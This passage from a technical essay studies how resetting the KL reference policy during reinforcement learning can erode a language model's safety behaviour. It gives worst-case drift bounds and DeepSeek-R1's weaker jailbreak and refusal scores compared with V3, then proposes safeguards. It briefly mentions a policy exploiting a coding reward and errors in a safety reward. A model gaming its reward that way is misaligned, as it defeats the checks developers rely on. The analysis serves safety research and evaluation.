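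When independence fails, the paper falls back on a worst-case bound, under which safety changes by at most √χ². Here χ² is a divergence that averages the squared relative change in each path's probability. If the reference solves a problem 20% of the time and a small β makes the best policy solve it every time, χ² is 4 and the bound is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1. The bound is also uninformative for any other prompt that the reference solves at most half the time and the best policy always solves, and a model usually learns the most from those prompts.

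The probability of any behaviour, such as refusing, can change over one stage by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of the stage's final policy from its reference on the same prompt. With 0.02 nats per stage, this is 10 percentage points. These limits add up across resets, so after ten stages the bound allows a change of up to 100 percentage points and no longer guarantees that any of the original behaviour remains.

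To guarantee a change of no more than 5 percentage points over 26 stages, as many as R1-Zero's run had, developers would have to keep the divergence on safety prompts below about 0.000007 nats per response in every stage. Real drift may be far smaller than the worst case, but developers can't establish that from a small KL to the latest reference.

Summing the KL values doesn't bound the distance from the starting policy either, as the four-stage example showed. In a related result, Cohen and colleagues prove that two policies can both have a tiny KL divergence from the same base model while the divergence between them is infinite.

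These bounds cover only prompts used to optimize or measure the policy. The idealized theory predicts no change in how the policy responds to a harmful request outside the training data. Any refusals lost on such requests come from training updates to weights shared across prompts, which the theory leaves out.

### DeepSeek-R1's safety scores

DeepSeek-R1 is a useful case because its developers reset the reference policy in at least the first round of reinforcement learning and then published safety tests. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the model with DeepSeek-V3, which was fine-tuned from the same base. The figures below are for results without DeepSeek's external filter.

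| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, in-house questions (%) | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| Unsafe answers, same questions with jailbreaks (%) | 36.4 | 85.9 |
| Safety score on HarmBench (%) | 67.0 | 35.0 |
| Average safety score on five other public benchmarks (%) | 96.4 | 96.1 |
| Safety score across 50 languages (%) | 75.3 | 74.2 |

The in-house test has 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, and GPT-4o judged the answers. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek combined these questions with 2,232 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. R1 refused 1.9% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 8.9% for V3. On ordinary questions, R1 gave more unsafe answers than V3, mainly about illegal activity and harm to people, but it did slightly better on discrimination.

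DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. The visible reasoning also lowers the score, which rises from 35.0 to 58.0 when the judge evaluates only the final answer. Neither factor explains the jailbreak result.

Comparing R1 with V3 can't show whether resets contributed, because the two models had different fine-tuning data and R1's long reasoning may itself make it more vulnerable to jailbreaks. DeepSeek also restarted from the base model after the first round, so resets in that round could affect R1 only through the training examples that the resulting model generated.

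R1's second round included a safety reward from a model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, and this reward should have improved R1's safety scores. DeepSeek doesn't report results for a version with a fixed reference policy, or safety scores for R1-Zero, the simplest of its reset runs. NVIDIA's published evaluations of its first reset run don't measure refusals.

### Readable reasoning

R1-Zero's style of reasoning changed a lot during its run, including late in training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. These changes don't make the text harder to read, and some of the increase probably reflects longer responses.

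A fixed reference would probably have done little to keep the reasoning in that run readable, because β was small and the base model had not been trained to reason clearly. For R1, DeepSeek relied on its language consistency reward instead.

A fixed reference would be more useful in a run like NVIDIA's, where the initial policy already wrote coherent reasoning. Developers could test this with fairly few resources by asking people, or a weaker model, to follow reasoning from each stage and spot planted mistakes, both in a run with a fixed reference and in one with resets.

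### Safeguards compatible with resets

The most direct safeguard is a second KL penalty that always uses the initial policy as its reference. Applying it to every training prompt would defeat much of the purpose of resetting. If this penalty had strength λ and each stage were optimized exactly, the policy would approach the optimum for a single fixed reference at β = λ, however many resets followed. In the coding example, λ = 0.5 would keep the exploit below 0.7% but would limit useful changes just as tightly.

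Developers can avoid this conflict by applying the second penalty only to safety prompts, where they want the old behaviour to remain. They can sample the initial policy's responses to these prompts once, store the acceptable ones and train the current policy to keep them likely, so they don't need to keep a second model in memory. NVIDIA, DeepSeek and Moonshot describe no such penalty for their runs.

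Logging the distance from the starting policy is easier, and Ackermann and colleagues did this in their small experiments. For safety, developers should measure this distance on harmful requests separately from mathematics, where large changes are expected. They should also report the total distance over a whole response, as Cohen and colleagues advise.

Developers can also test each snapshot for safety before it becomes the reference, whereas NVIDIA judges checkpoints by task scores. The test should compare each snapshot with the initial policy as well as the previous reference. If refusals fell by one point per stage, each snapshot would look almost as safe as the last, but refusals would have fallen 25 points after 25 resets.

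The test also needs enough prompts. The rise from 9.9% to 15.7% that Cho and colleagues measured was clear with 1,000 prompts. With 100, the standard error of the difference would be nearly five percentage points, and developers could easily dismiss the rise as noise.

Training directly for safety doesn't depend on the reference policy. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with a safety objective raised safety scores while accuracy on GPQA Diamond barely changed, from 49.2% to 49.7%. Supervised safety training lowered it to 47.5%. A safety reward still applies after each reset, but the policy can exploit errors in it, as it can with any reward.

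Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human demonstrator assigns to it, and assigns the leftover probability to requesting help. If one of these models is correct, a policy is guaranteed to be at least as close to the demonstrator as it is to this reference. Nobody had a practical way to build such a reference when they wrote. Replacing it with an ordinary snapshot of the policy would lose the guarantee, so keeping the guarantee would require building a new cautious reference from human behaviour at each reset.

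DeepSeek uses an external filter for its own service. When a conversation contains words from a list of risky terms, DeepSeek-V3 reviews it and can withdraw the answer. The filter lowered R1's rate of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%, and from 85.9% to 4.3% under jailbreaks, although the system then refused 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts. People who download R1 and run it themselves have no such filter unless they build one.
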